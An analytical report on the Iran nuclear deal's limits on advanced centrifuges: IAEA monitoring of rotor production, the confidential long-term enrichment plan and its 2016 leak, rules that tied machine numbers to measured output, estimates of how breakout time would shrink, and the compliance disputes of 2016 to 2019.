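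Iran could start building a reserve of IR-6s and IR-8s at the end of year 8, in January 2024. For the next two years it could make up to 200 of each model per year, but without rotors. After year 10 it could make complete machines at the same rate. It had to store the centrifuges above ground at Natanz, under continuous IAEA monitoring, until it needed them for final assembly.

By January 2026, Iran could therefore have had 400 IR-6s and 400 IR-8s that lacked only their rotors. With rotors installed, they would have had a combined capacity of 7,800 SWU a year (6.5 for each IR-6 and 13 for each IR-8), about one and a half times that of the 5,060 IR-1s.

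The negotiators excluded the rotor, which separates the uranium isotopes and is one of the hardest parts to make. It must be made of a material such as carbon fibre or high-strength steel to survive at full speed, and engineers must balance it precisely. Without a rotor, a centrifuge is a casing with a motor, bearings and pipes. Making 200 of these a year would give a factory practice in producing most of the parts, but no one could spin the machines to test whether they worked.

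Without a stock of rotors, Iran could finish the machines early only by making 800 rotors under IAEA surveillance or by secretly building a second set of workshops. In this respect the deal was stricter than the 2014 proposal by Glaser and colleagues, which would have let Iran store complete sets of parts.

This protection lasted only until January 2026, when Iran could start making complete machines and the cap of 5,060 IR-1s ended. By then, Iran would already have the casings and most of the other parts.

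### What inspectors could count

Every centrifuge, including any in a secret plant, needs a rotor, so manufacturing monitoring focused on rotor tubes and bellows. Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of all its tubes and bellows, including those inside finished centrifuges, and report every change. Inspectors could number and count them.

Iran also had to declare all the places and equipment it used to make them. The equipment included cores called mandrels, flow-forming machines, which thin a metal tube by pressing it against a mandrel, and filament-winding machines, which wrap fibre around one. The IAEA could monitor all this equipment continuously, with measures such as cameras and seals, to check that Iran used it only for permitted centrifuges.

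The checks had different end dates, counted from January 2016.

| Rule or check | In force until |
|---|---|
| Recombined streams in IR-6 and IR-8 tests | January 2026 |
| Continuous monitoring of stored centrifuges and equipment | January 2031 |
| Access to the Natanz plants, daily if the IAEA asked | January 2031 |
| Natanz as the only site for enrichment and related research | January 2031 |
| Inventory of rotor tubes and bellows, and monitoring of the machines that make them | January 2036 |
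| Yearly confirmation that research matched Iran's long-term plan | End of the plan |

The checks on rotors would outlast the ten-year cap on IR-1s by ten years. This matters because better centrifuges make a secret plant easier to hide.

For the yearly confirmation, the IAEA would compare the "nature and scope and scale" of Iran's enrichment and research with the long-term plan. Outsiders could not repeat the comparison while the plan was confidential. Annex I allowed the IAEA to share the plan with Joint Commission members, and the Obama administration gave it to Congress, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2016).

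On 14 January 2016, two days before the deal took effect, the Joint Commission also agreed on the template for describing each centrifuge model. It had nine entries, including the rotor's length, inner diameter and material, the number of bellows and the machine's estimated yearly output. For the advanced models, the rotor's length could differ from the stated value by up to 5 percent and its inner diameter by up to 2 percent. The casing's height could differ by up to 10 percent and its outer diameter by up to 5 percent. Any other departure from the template needed the Joint Commission's approval.

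The template had no entry for rotor speed, so an IR-4 that spun faster but had the same dimensions and materials would have matched every physical entry. The output entry was more restrictive, but the Joint Commission defined it as an estimate for the fully developed machine. A high estimate would have given Iran room to improve the IR-4 without asking for approval. The published decision does not include the numbers Iran supplied.

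Using a stronger material is one way to make a rotor survive higher speeds, and these controls would have made that harder for Iran. The template recorded the technical specifications of the rotor material or the maker's name for it. For composites such as carbon fibre, the specifications were the breaking strength and the stiffness relative to weight. Iran had to keep rotor material in special stores under IAEA surveillance, and the agency checked the specifications before any material went in. Iran could use its own material instead if the IAEA tested samples and kept the material under control until the workshop used it.

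Imports of rotor material went through the procurement channel, which the deal set up to approve nuclear-related sales to Iran. The channel covered goods on the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of countries that coordinate their nuclear export rules. The lists include high-strength carbon fibre, maraging steel and the machines that turn them into rotors. The EEAS's *Annex IV* required the exporter's government to submit a proposal naming the buyer, the intended use and the place of use. An Iranian authority had to certify the use.

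The proposal went to a working group of Iran and the six powers, which had up to 30 working days to decide. A single objection blocked it, unless two members referred it to the Joint Commission and the Commission approved it by consensus. The sale also needed UN Security Council approval. For rotor material, the IAEA would check the specifications outside Iran and track the shipment, for instance with seals, until it reached the monitored store.

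Carbon fibre smuggled in without approval would still have been hard to use in a declared workshop, because inspectors would check that each rotor tube came from material they had cleared.

Inspectors could track other components much less closely. The production limit applied to every centrifuge component, but the inventory covered only rotor tubes and bellows, so Iran could have made extra casings, motors or bearings without changing the inventory. Inspectors also could not monitor computer simulations, which Annex I left unrestricted, or measure know-how. An inspector at the pilot plant could count ten IR-6s in a cascade and confirm that the streams were recombined, but might not know that the engineers had just found out why their bearings kept failing.

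If the IAEA suspected that Iran had an undeclared centrifuge workshop, it would ask for an explanation, and it would request access if the answer did not satisfy it. If they had not settled the matter within 14 days of that request, the Joint Commission had seven days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by five votes out of eight. Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days. Enrichment plants can leave traces of uranium that inspectors may find long afterwards, but a workshop that only makes rotors handles no uranium, so Iran might have been able to empty one within the 24 days without leaving such evidence.

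### How monitoring of manufacturing ended

The controls on material failed first. According to the IAEA's *September 2019 Board Report* (2019) of 26 September, inspectors confirmed on 24 September 2019 that Iran had started making rotor tubes with carbon fibre that was not under continuous surveillance. The agency could no longer be sure what the rotors contained, but it could still monitor their manufacture and did not lose count of them until later. Iran also used the declared equipment to make centrifuges for cascades that the deal did not allow. In January 2021, it began mechanical tests at a workshop at Natanz that was not a permitted test site.

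On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped applying the deal's monitoring measures altogether, following a law passed by its parliament. It no longer reported its production of rotors and bellows or let inspectors verify the inventory. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes a stopgap that Iran and the agency had agreed on two days earlier. The agency's equipment would keep recording for up to three months, but inspectors would not see the data. If Iran returned to the deal, they could use the recordings to reconstruct what had happened in the meantime. In May the two sides extended the arrangement by a month. When that month ended, the IAEA had only informal indications that its equipment was still recording.

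The recordings soon had a gap. Iran removed four IAEA cameras from a centrifuge component workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, after an incident there on 23 June 2021. When inspectors saw the cameras in September, one had been destroyed and another was badly damaged. They recovered the data storage from three, but the destroyed camera's data storage and recording unit were missing.

In June 2022, at Iran's request, the IAEA removed all the equipment it had installed for the deal, including 27 cameras. For almost eleven months, nothing recorded the production of rotors and bellows. On 2 and 3 May 2023 the agency installed cameras at workshops in Esfahan that make both parts, but at the end of that month it was still asking Iran to agree on access to the old and new recordings.

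The new cameras could not replace the lost record. Inspectors rely on continuity of knowledge, which means they can trust the current count because they could check every change since the first one. The IAEA concluded in 2023 that it could not restore this continuity for centrifuges, rotors or bellows, even if Iran returned fully to the deal. It would have to start again with a new inventory. It also could not rule out that Iran had made significantly more of these items than inspectors had previously observed at the declared sites, so rotors could be missing from the new inventory without the inspectors' knowledge.

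The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024) reports that inspectors had last verified centrifuge research in August 2024, but centrifuge manufacturing in February 2021. The dates differ because Iran continued to apply its ordinary safeguards agreement, which covers nuclear material. Inspectors could therefore still enter the pilot plant and count the machines running on uranium, until they lost access to the enrichment plants in June 2025. Routine monitoring of the rotor workshops, which held no uranium, had depended on the deal.

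## The long-term plan for years 8 to 13

The cap of 5,060 IR-1s and most of the testing limits ran for ten years. Iran's long-term enrichment and enrichment R&D plan, which covered the deal through the end of year 13, determined what Iran could install after that. Under the plan, Iran would replace its IR-1s with fewer, better centrifuges, and the number would depend on how much each machine produced. For those three years, the deal would therefore roughly limit Iran's separative work instead of its number of IR-1s.

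### An Iranian document that the six powers approved

The plan was formally Iran's, but according to the Institute for Science and International Security, Iran and the United States negotiated its contents intensively and the six powers approved them. Iran then submitted it to the IAEA as part of its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access than ordinary safeguards. The IAEA (2016) confirmed on Implementation Day that it had received the plan.

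Paragraph 52 of Annex I, in the text published by the EEAS, made the plan part of the deal by stating that Iran "will abide by its voluntary commitments as expressed in" the plan. Iranian politicians emphasised the word "voluntary". In early 2016 the Financial Tribune, an Iranian newspaper, quoted Vahid Ahmadi, a member of parliament's national security commission, as saying that Iran had sent the plan to notify the IAEA, not to ask for its approval. He added that no country had objected at the time, so the West could not object later. Another member, Mansour Haqiqatpour, said Iran's atomic energy organisation had compiled the plan without telling parliament the details.

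The rest of the deal suggests that the plan was binding, although Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* also read "voluntary" literally and called the plan "neither restrictive nor binding". The main text, reproduced by the Iran Primer, describes everything that Iran and the other parties undertook as "voluntary measures". If the word made the plan optional, it would have made the 5,060-machine cap optional too. Paragraph 52 also required the IAEA to check each year that Iran was following the plan, which would be odd if the plan were only a forecast.

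Iran Watch's reading is more convincing where the plan's wording is loose. In several places, Iran "will plan to" or "would plan to" act, and the sections that the Institute published include no procedure for amending the plan. The Institute feared that Iran would one day revise the plan on its own and install machines faster, and was unsure what the other parties could do about it. They could have restored sanctions, which American officials described in the White House's *Background Conference Call on Iran* (2015) as the answer to "significant non-compliance". Any one of them could have started this process without the others' agreement, but it would have had to decide that a faster schedule was serious enough to risk the whole deal. If none did, little would have limited Iran's enrichment capacity after January 2026, because the cap in Annex I would have ended.

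### The leak and the charge of a secret deal

On 18 July 2016 the Associated Press (AP) reported the plan's contents. A diplomat who had worked on Iran's nuclear programme for more than a decade had given AP the document, and a second diplomat who also had it confirmed that it was authentic. The first version of the story (Associated Press, 2016) called it "the only secret text" linked to the deal. The longer version, *Document shows less limits on Iran nuke work* (Associated Press, 2016), described it as confidential and as the only text that the parties had not made public.

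Critics treated the document as a secret side deal. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied in *Is There a New Secret Side Deal With Iran?* (2016) that the parties had always acknowledged the plan publicly, that the six powers had access to it and that Congress had access to its substance. State Department spokesman Mark Toner made the same case at a press briefing published by the department (2016). A reporter answered that a document the public cannot read is in some sense secret. Toner accepted that the details were new to the public.

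The "side deal" half of the charge was the weaker one, because anyone who read Annex I in July 2015 could see that a plan existed, that Iran had to follow it and that it provided for more enrichment later. In an interview with NPR (2015) that April, before the deal was finished, President Obama had also described a "relevant fear" that advanced centrifuges would cut breakout time "almost down to zero" in years 13 to 15.

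The plan's numbers, however, were secret. Annex I specified that Iran would start making parts for the IR-6 and IR-8 at the end of year 8, but not how many IR-2ms or IR-4s it could run in years 11 to 13. Paragraph 55 called for an agreed way to measure the output of three models without explaining what the measurements were for. Without these details, the Institute estimated in August 2015, after talking to American and European officials, that breakout time would be six months at year 13. It cut the estimate to four months after seeing the plan.

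The Institute published the plan's wording on 2 August 2016, arguing that nothing in it was more sensitive than the rest of the deal. It thought Iran had probably insisted on confidentiality. Iran objected to the leak. *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security* (Davenport, 2016) reports that Iran asked the IAEA to review how it protected confidential information, and that the agency denied leaking anything. Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister, sounded less troubled. Fox News' *Iran's FM extolls country's ability to restore nuke program* reports that he called the document a "matter of pride".

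### The build-up

The table gives the plan's schedule, with dates counted from Implementation Day. The last row comes from Annex I, because the plan stopped at the end of year 13.

| Period | Dates | IR-2m and IR-4 | IR-6 and IR-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 9 and 10 | January 2024 to January 2026 | In storage, apart from permitted tests | Up to 200 of each a year, without rotors; tests of up to 30 of each from July 2024 |
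| Year 11 and first half of year 12 | January 2026 to July 2027 | Start replacing the IR-1s | Tests of up to 30 of each |
| Second half of year 12 and year 13 | July 2027 to January 2029 | Reach 2,500 to 3,500 machines in total | One cascade of up to 150 IR-6s and one of up to 84 IR-8s |
| Years 14 and 15 | January 2029 to January 2031 | No limit on numbers | Up to 200 of each a year, complete |

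Several accounts put these dates a year later. AP wrote that Iran would start replacing its centrifuges in January 2027, "11 years after the deal was implemented", and Davenport also gave 2027. The Institute placed the start of year 10 in early 2026 and year 11 in 2027. But in August 2016 it wrote that the deal was in its first year, which would mean that year 10 began in January 2025 and year 11 in January 2026. AP seems to have taken "year 11" to mean eleven years after implementation.

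The earlier date also fits the rest of the deal better. Annex I limited Iran to 5,060 IR-1s "for 10 years", a period that ended in January 2026. If year 11 had started in January 2027, neither that cap nor the plan's build-up rules would have applied in the year between. Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) also dates the first expirations to January 2026, and according to CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, the restrictions would hold breakout time at one year until about 2026.

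The build-up was to start at the end of year 8, when Iran would "begin to build necessary appropriate manufacturing capacity". The Institute took this to mean that Iran could then buy equipment and materials for larger workshops and, by implication, not before. For the first two years, many of these purchases would probably have needed approval through the procurement channel. The channel was to close around the end of year 10, just as Iran began making complete centrifuges, so the Institute suggested extending it for another ten years.

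From the start of year 11, Iran would take IR-2ms and IR-4s out of storage and use them to produce enriched uranium, removing IR-1s as it went. Enrichment capacity would rise at a "roughly linear rate" until the end of year 13. Iran had only about 1,300 stored machines, made up of about 1,000 IR-2ms from the main plant and a 164-machine test cascade of each model, so it would have had to make another 1,200 to 2,200 to reach the plan's totals. Making 400 to 730 a year for three years would have given its workshops practice in producing advanced centrifuges in large numbers.

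The IR-6 and IR-8 would advance more slowly. For the first year and a half after year 10, Iran could still run no more than 30 of each on uranium. In July 2027 it could start testing a lead cascade, or first full-scale cascade, of each model. Running 150 IR-6s for the remaining eighteen months would add 225 machine-years of experience, more than the roughly 170 that the IR-6 test cascades could accumulate in the whole first decade. But the trial would be shorter than the two years Salehi had described as normal.

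Iran could also have made far more IR-6s and IR-8s than it could install. If it had made 200 of each a year from January 2024, it would have had 1,000 of each by January 2029, while the lead cascades would have held only 150 IR-6s and 84 IR-8s. At the cascade outputs the Institute expected (6.5 SWU a year for each IR-6 and 13 for each IR-8), all 2,000 would have had a combined capacity of 19,500 SWU a year. Annex I would have required Iran to store the surplus under IAEA monitoring.

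Another clause in the plan should have prevented such a surplus by requiring production to be "consistent with the numbers and inventory necessary" for the programme. But as the Institute pointed out, neither the deal nor the plan defined "consistent". Iran wanted to expand quickly after year 13, and could have used that to justify making hundreds or even thousands of machines in advance. The Institute worried mostly about the IR-2m and IR-4.

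### How output set the number of machines

Under the plan, the number of IR-2ms and IR-4s Iran could install depended on their output. An equivalence rule in a footnote allowed fewer machines if each produced more. Iran could install up to 3,500 IR-4s if each produced 3.6 SWU a year or less, and up to 2,500 if each produced 5 or more. Between those outputs, the limit was "inversely proportional" to output, so a 10 percent gain in output would lower it by about 9 percent. Similar limits applied to the IR-2m.

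The two ends of the range differ slightly, since 3,500 machines at 3.6 SWU give 12,600 SWU a year and 2,500 at 5 SWU give 12,500. The Institute ignored the difference and used 12,500 as the plan's baseline. For outputs between 3.6 and 5 SWU, the number of machines is therefore 12,500 divided by the output of each one.

| Output per machine (SWU a year) | Machines allowed | Total output (SWU a year) |
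|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,500 | 10,500 |
| 3.7 | about 3,380 | 12,500 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| 6 | 2,500 | 15,000 |

With centrifuges of only 3 SWU each, Iran would have fallen short of 12,500 SWU, because it would have needed 4,167 machines and could install only 3,500. In the middle of the performance range, better machines would not have increased the plant's output. Raising the IR-2m from 3.7 to 5 SWU, a 35 percent improvement, would only have reduced the number of machines Iran could install by about 880.

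Above 5 SWU per machine, the rule would have stopped reducing the number of centrifuges, and Iran would have kept the whole gain in output. The Institute noted that 2,500 machines at 6 SWU each would produce 15,000 SWU a year, a fifth more than the baseline of 12,500, and concluded that the rule gave Iran a reason to increase rotor speeds. Without a lower limit on the number of machines, Iran would have been allowed 2,083 at 6 SWU, which would have kept the total at 12,500 and removed that reason.

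In 2016 Iran was some way from being able to use the loophole, because the IR-2m and IR-4 fell short of 5 SWU even in theory. Iran would have had to improve either model by around 60 percent to average 6 SWU. The negotiators may have thought that these models would never exceed 5 SWU, but they did not publicly explain why they stopped the correction there.

Even when it worked perfectly, the rule limited capacity only during those three years. An IR-4 that had reached 5 SWU would not have increased the plant's permitted output in year 13. But in year 14 the limit on the number of centrifuges would have ended, and each one Iran added would have been a third more productive than the 2016 version.

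Under the same rule, if Iran installed both models, it would work out the numbers proportionally. If it kept some IR-1s running, it would have to give up an equivalent number of better machines. Keeping 1,000 IR-1s, counted at 1 SWU each, would have meant giving up about 270 IR-2ms at 3.7 SWU each. The IR-1's real output was 0.9 to 1.0 SWU, so the exchange slightly favoured scrapping the old machines, which was the plan's stated aim.

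### Measuring a cascade

Because the number of machines depended on measured output, both sides had to agree on a test, which they did two days before the deal took effect. The EEAS's *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution to the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4* (2016) set the IR-1's output at 1.0 SWU a year "based on historic experience", so only the IR-2m and IR-4 needed measuring.

Iran would install and measure its first production cascade at the beginning of year 11, and the result would determine how many more cascades it could add. It would then repeat the test every eight months until the end of year 13, on a cascade the IAEA chose at random. Inspectors would check that every centrifuge was running, the valves were set as Iran had declared, and the cascade was arranged as it would be in production. Iran would feed in natural uranium and, once the flow had settled, collect the product and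 tails for three hours.

The output per machine follows from the weights and the enrichment levels. The formula uses the value function V(x) from the standard calculation of separative work:

SWU per machine per year = [P·V(p) + W·V(w) − (P + W)·V(f)] × (one year ÷ T) ÷ n

P and W are the kilograms of uranium in the product and the tails. p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the tails and natural uranium. T is the length of the measurement, three hours, and n is the number of centrifuges.

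As an invented example, suppose a cascade of 164 IR-2ms produces 57 grams of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent and 511 grams of tails at 0.4 percent in three hours. The separative work is about 0.207 SWU. A year has 2,920 three-hour periods, so the cascade would do about 605 SWU a year, or 3.7 per machine. Under the equivalence rule, Iran could then install about 3,380 machines, enough for 20 cascades of this size.

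The official result was the average of two measurements at the normal feed rate. Runs at higher and lower feed rates did not count toward the average, but they would presumably have shown whether Iran had picked a feed rate at which the machines performed badly.

Iran would have had some reason to seek a low test result, because between 3.6 and 5 SWU, a lower result would have let it install more machines. Iran specified the normal rotor speed itself, and the inspectors checked that the machines ran at that speed during the test. If Iran had IR-4s capable of 5 SWU but declared a lower speed at which they produced only 3.6, it could have installed 3,500 of them. At full speed they would have produced 17,500 SWU a year instead of 12,500.

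Running the plant faster between tests would have been risky, because inspectors also tracked how much uranium it enriched. But Iran could have saved the extra speed for a breakout, and inspectors would not have seen it in production records. The deal's other controls, such as the agreed description of each model, might have made inspectors suspicious of an IR-4 that had an unusually strong rotor but ran unusually slowly.

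The limit on the number of machines would be adjusted after each test. For example, if the IR-4's result rose from 3.8 to 4.2 SWU, the number allowed would fall from about 3,290 to 2,980. During the build-up, Iran could usually have complied with a lower limit by installing fewer new machines, without removing any.

The public learned of this procedure only in December 2016. According to Iran's state news agency (IRNA, 2016), the foreign ministry published it with other Joint Commission decisions to forestall "baseless reports" in the Western press.

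### How short breakout time would become

The estimates of breakout time under the plan ranged from about six months to a few weeks, mostly because their authors assumed different plants.

The Institute assumed that Iran would follow the plan exactly. It added 12,500 SWU a year from the IR-2ms and IR-4s, 975 from the 150 IR-6s and 1,092 from the 84 IR-8s, for a total of 14,567. This was about three times the capacity of the 5,060 IR-1s, so it divided the official breakout time of twelve months by three to get four months. It assumed that Iran had 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and left out any uranium enriched to near 20 percent and any centrifuges in storage. It also assumed that the IR-6 and IR-8 would reach 80 percent of their theoretical output in full cascades, which no one had tested. This last assumption makes little difference, because the same method gives just under five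 months without those two cascades.

AP estimated that breakout time would fall from a year to six months "or less", because it found that the new machines would enrich uranium at more than twice the rate of the old ones. This is consistent with the Institute's figure, since 12,500 SWU is about two and a half times the capacity of the IR-1s.

Olli Heinonen, the former IAEA safeguards chief, gave a much lower estimate in *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank whose director opposed the deal. He wrote that breakout time under the plan would shrink to "a few weeks or less". He showed no calculation but discussed Iran's ambition to reach 100,000 SWU a year. By the Institute's method, a plant of that size would have a breakout time of about 18 days.

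By Heinonen's figures, such a plant would have needed 20,000 to 25,000 IR-2ms or 7,000 to 10,000 IR-8s. The plan allowed nothing close to that before year 14. Heinonen also expected Iran to be able to install IR-8s in large quantities from year 10, but the plan limited Iran to one cascade of 84 until the end of year 13. He wrote four days before the Institute published the plan's wording. His estimate is plausible for a much larger plant after the plan ended, but not for the plant the plan described.

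A bigger stock of enriched uranium would also have shortened breakout time. Heinonen calculated that if Iran kept the roughly 100 kilograms it was producing each month, breakout time would fall to half a year within a few months, even without new centrifuges. To do this, Iran would have had to break the 300-kilogram limit or find a way around it, for instance by storing uranium abroad without selling it.

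The American government disputed AP's figure of six months for breakout time. Toner said that breakout time would not "go off a cliff" or be cut in half by year 11. JTA's *Secret add-on to Iran deal reportedly allows stepped-up nukes production by 2027* reports that an unidentified diplomat told AP the time would come down gradually, largely because the limit on Iran's stock lasted until year 15.

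The limit on the stock would have stopped breakout time from falling even further, but it is not a reason to doubt the estimates, which were already based on a stock of 300 kilograms. The decline would have been gradual because Iran had to add capacity at a steady rate. Applying the Institute's method to each year of the build-up gives the following figures.

| End of | Date | Capacity (SWU a year) | Breakout time |
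|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | January 2026 | 5,060 | 12 months |
| Year 11 | January 2027 | about 8,200 | 7.4 months |
| Year 12 | January 2028 | about 11,400 | 5.3 months |
| Year 13 | January 2029 | about 14,600 | 4.2 months |

Toner was therefore right about year 11 and AP about the period as a whole. Breakout time would have fallen below six months during year 12. Straight-line scaling may exaggerate the effect, so the real decline might have been somewhat slower.

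Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, disagreed, telling AP that the plan did not contradict the government's promise of a one-year breakout time for ten years. His account matches what American officials told reporters on the day the deal was announced, which was that the president required at least one year of breakout time for ten years. Obama had been less careful in the NPR interview, where he also spoke of "purchasing for 13, 14, 15 years" the assurance of a one-year breakout time, well beyond what the plan provided.

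How much a four-month breakout time would have mattered depends on why the deal aimed for a year. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under Obama, wrote in 2022 that the year was meant to leave enough time for an international response, according to the Congressional Research Service. Four months would still have been longer than the two to three months estimated before the deal, and inspectors would have had daily access to the plant. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cited such safeguards, and the limits on Iran's enrichment level and stock of enriched uranium, when it argued that the plan was not a threat. The stock limit gives real protection because a country with little enriched uranium has to start a breakout mostly from natural uranium. The 3.67 percent limit on enrichment gives less, since a country that has decided to make a bomb will ignore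 it.

After year 13, breakout time could have fallen much further. Moniz confirmed that Iran would be free to install any number of advanced centrifuges, though Annex I still appeared to limit production of the IR-6 and IR-8. Iran Watch reports that in October 2015 Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, called for a plan to reach 190,000 SWU a year within 15 years, which would have been 13 times the capacity planned for the end of year 13. Obama's "almost down to zero" would fairly describe the breakout time at a plant that size, if Iran could have built it.

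These estimates all concern declared plants. The Congressional Research Service points out that the US government long thought Iran was more likely to make weapon-grade uranium at a secret site. From year 11, Iran's workshops would have been making complete advanced centrifuges, and inspectors would have had to rely mainly on the inventory of rotor tubes and bellows to make sure that none of these machines went missing.

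## Disputes over the testing limits, 2016 to 2019

Iran never reached the later stages of the long-term plan under the deal because it began to exceed the limits in 2019. Until then, only the early testing rules mattered in practice. They allowed Iran to test a cascade of roughly 10 IR-6s with uranium and, from 2017, a single IR-8. Iran and the other parties soon disagreed about how much these rules permitted.

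The IAEA's quarterly reports record what inspectors verified, but for three years they gave few details of centrifuge research. In a typical report, from February 2017, the agency found that Iran's research "with and without uranium" had stayed "within the limits defined in the JCPOA" (quoted in Albright and Stricker, 2017, *Analysis of the IAEA’s Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report*). Most of what the public knows about the disputes comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, which seldom named its sources.

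The Institute knew the rules well, having published the plan's wording, but it made mistakes. In May 2017 it reported that Iran said it had begun mass-producing advanced centrifuges, and that Iran could therefore be in "material breach" of the deal. A day later the Institute corrected a mistranslation in the Iranian press. In the revised version, *Is Iran Mass Producing Advanced Gas Centrifuge Components?*, Albright and Heinonen (2017) wrote only that Iran said it could start mass production at short notice. Derek Davison, a critic of the Institute, quoted the original "material breach" wording on the website LobeLog and thought the answer to the headline question was no.

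### The cascade of "roughly 10"

Under the long-term plan, Iran could test "roughly 10" IR-6 centrifuges together until about April 2020. *Update on Iran's Compliance with the JCPOA Nuclear Limits* (Albright, 2017) reports that Iran ran a cascade of 13 to 15. Albright had told a House subcommittee in April 2017 that Iran interpreted "roughly 10" as allowing 15. He thought 10 plus or minus one was a reasonable reading, and said most others did too.

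The word "roughly" must have allowed some excess, because Annex I set a firm limit of "up to 10" for the IR-4 cascade. But Iran's margin of 50 percent is hard to reconcile with the rest of the timetable. The same margin would have allowed 30 machines at the next stage, which was limited to "roughly 20", but Annex I did not allow 30 until July 2024.

The Trump administration and its European allies insisted on a limit of 10 IR-6 centrifuges. By September 2017 Albright assumed that Iran had complied, and in May 2019 the IAEA reported that Iran was testing no more than 10 IR-6s with uranium.

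The extra machines gave Iran little benefit. Even if it had run five more than allowed from January 2016 to August 2017, it would have gained about 8 machine-years of experience, compared with the roughly 170 that the timetable allowed for the IR-6 cascades by January 2026. Albright called the publicly known research violations "not that significant", but objected to them as part of a pattern of low-level cheating that he blamed the Obama administration for tolerating.

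### Eight rotors for the IR-8

Iran first fed uranium into an IR-8 on 21 January 2017, which Albright and Stricker considered consistent with the plan. At that stage Iran could run one IR-8 with uranium and as many as two more without it. Albright reported that by August Iran had built eight rotor assemblies, each a complete set of joined rotor tubes.

Annex I allowed Iran to make rotors only to meet its research needs and only in a way "consistent with" its long-term plan. Albright argued that eight IR-8s were too many because the plan did not provide for a stock of them. The Institute for Science and International Security had described a similar argument a year earlier, when Iran appeared to be making, or trying to make, more components than it needed to replace broken centrifuges.

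A research programme needs spares, but the deal set a number only for the IR-1. With three IR-8s in use, eight rotors would have left five spares. That would be a lot for a reliable machine, but the IR-8 was unreliable.

In May 2019, the IAEA verified that Iran had used its declared equipment to make rotor tubes and bellows only for centrifuges needed for permitted activities. It did not publish a count of IR-8 rotors. At 13 SWU a year each, eight IR-8s would have added only about 2 percent to the capacity of the 5,060 IR-1s. The more serious concern was that Iran could use a loose reading of "consistent" to build many more.

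### The breakages of 2017

All but one of the IR-8s then broke, along with many of the IR-6s. Albright attributed the failures to the machines' carbon-fibre bellows, which have to flex when the long rotor bends as it accelerates through certain speeds. Carbon-fibre bellows had already cracked in the IR-4.

The IR-8 was more vulnerable to bellows failure than the IR-6 because it had four rotor tubes joined by three bellows, while the IR-6 had two tubes and one bellows. If each bellows had a 50% chance of surviving a test (an invented figure) and one failure destroyed the machine, half the IR-6s would survive but only one in eight IR-8s. These proportions happen to match the reported losses, but eight machines are too few to establish a failure rate, and a longer rotor may also put more strain on each joint.

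Albright called the result "accidental compliance". The breakages had brought Iran closer to complying with the limits on centrifuge numbers, but he warned that Iran could replace the machines within weeks or a few months and might even cite the breakages as a reason to make more rotors than before. He was right that one could infer little about Iran's intentions from the lower numbers. Breakage was probably not the whole explanation for the IR-6 cascade, though, since he also credited American pressure with improving Iran's compliance.

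Iran turned to the shorter IR-6s, which has a single rotor tube and no bellows. The deal allowed Iran to test up to two of these without uranium. Albright did not specify how many Iran was running or whether it fed them uranium, and he did not list this work as a violation. The IR-6s was not among the models the IAEA found Iran testing with uranium in May 2019.

The Washington Examiner's *Is Iran Pushing the Envelope on Its Nuclear Deal?* quoted President Hassan Rouhani citing the IR-8's tests with uranium as evidence that critics had been too pessimistic about the deal's restrictions. Albright, by contrast, called the machine "a creative lemon". The Iran Times (February 2019) reported Salehi's claim that Iran had been feeding uranium into IR-8s for three years and could mass-produce them whenever its leaders gave the order. According to the IAEA, the feeding had begun two years earlier.

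Three months later Iran was still testing a single IR-8 with uranium. If the plan's stages were equal in length, it would have been allowed to test three from about December 2018, which suggests that the machine's faults held Iran back more than the rule did.

### Quality assurance at Kalaye Electric

The deal allowed "quality assurance", the checking of manufactured rotors, at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, but Kalaye was not one of the two sites where Iran could carry out mechanical tests. In March 2017, Albright and Stricker relayed allegations that Iran was using quality assurance at Kalaye, and possibly elsewhere, as cover for additional mechanical tests. Albright repeated the charge that September, this time about IR-8 rotor assemblies specifically.

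He still wrote "allegedly", and gave no figures for the number of rotors or the hours they ran. The Institute also did not report Iran's answer, which was presumably that the work was quality assurance. The IAEA did not discuss the matter in its reports. The agency's February 2017 finding covered research without uranium, so it counts against the allegation, unless the inspectors regarded the spinning as quality assurance and left it out of their assessment.

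Checking a new rotor and doing development work can look identical, since engineers spin a rotor without uranium in both. A short run is enough for a check, while running the rotor for weeks to find out when it fails is development. A limit on running time would have separated the two more clearly than the purpose of the work did. Albright still listed the dispute as open in late August 2017.

Albright and Stricker also reported that Iran had used an IR-6 at Kalaye to separate stable (non-radioactive) isotopes of elements other than uranium, after the deal was concluded in July 2015 but before it took effect in January 2016. The deal provided for such work with IR-1s and did not mention advanced models. It was unclear whether Iran continued the work after the deal took effect. Doing so would have let Iran gain experience with an IR-6 outside the uranium tests that the timetable restricted.

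From the summer of 2016 to early 2017, inspectors made short-notice visits to at least two sites at Natanz connected with rotor assembly. At one of them, a new workshop near the pilot plant, they found much of the equipment still in boxes. Albright and Stricker judged that the workshop's existence was consistent with the deal.

### Carbon fibre from before the deal

The IAEA had to test samples of Iran's own carbon fibre before workshops could make rotors from it. According to Albright, Iran was still refusing in August 2017 to allow tests of fibre it had acquired before Implementation Day.

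He did not give Iran's reasons. Iran could have argued that it had to provide samples only when it wanted to use a batch, so fibre stored in a warehouse needed no test. It may also have feared that samples would help identify suppliers who had broken sanctions. Without a sample, inspectors could not confirm that the material matched Iran's description.

By May 2019 the IAEA had reported that Iran had made rotor tubes from carbon fibre that the agency had sampled and tested, all of it under surveillance. This satisfied the rule for the tubes Iran declared, but the agency did not say whether it had tested all the older fibre. The dispute stopped mattering that September, when Iran began using fibre that was not under continuous surveillance.

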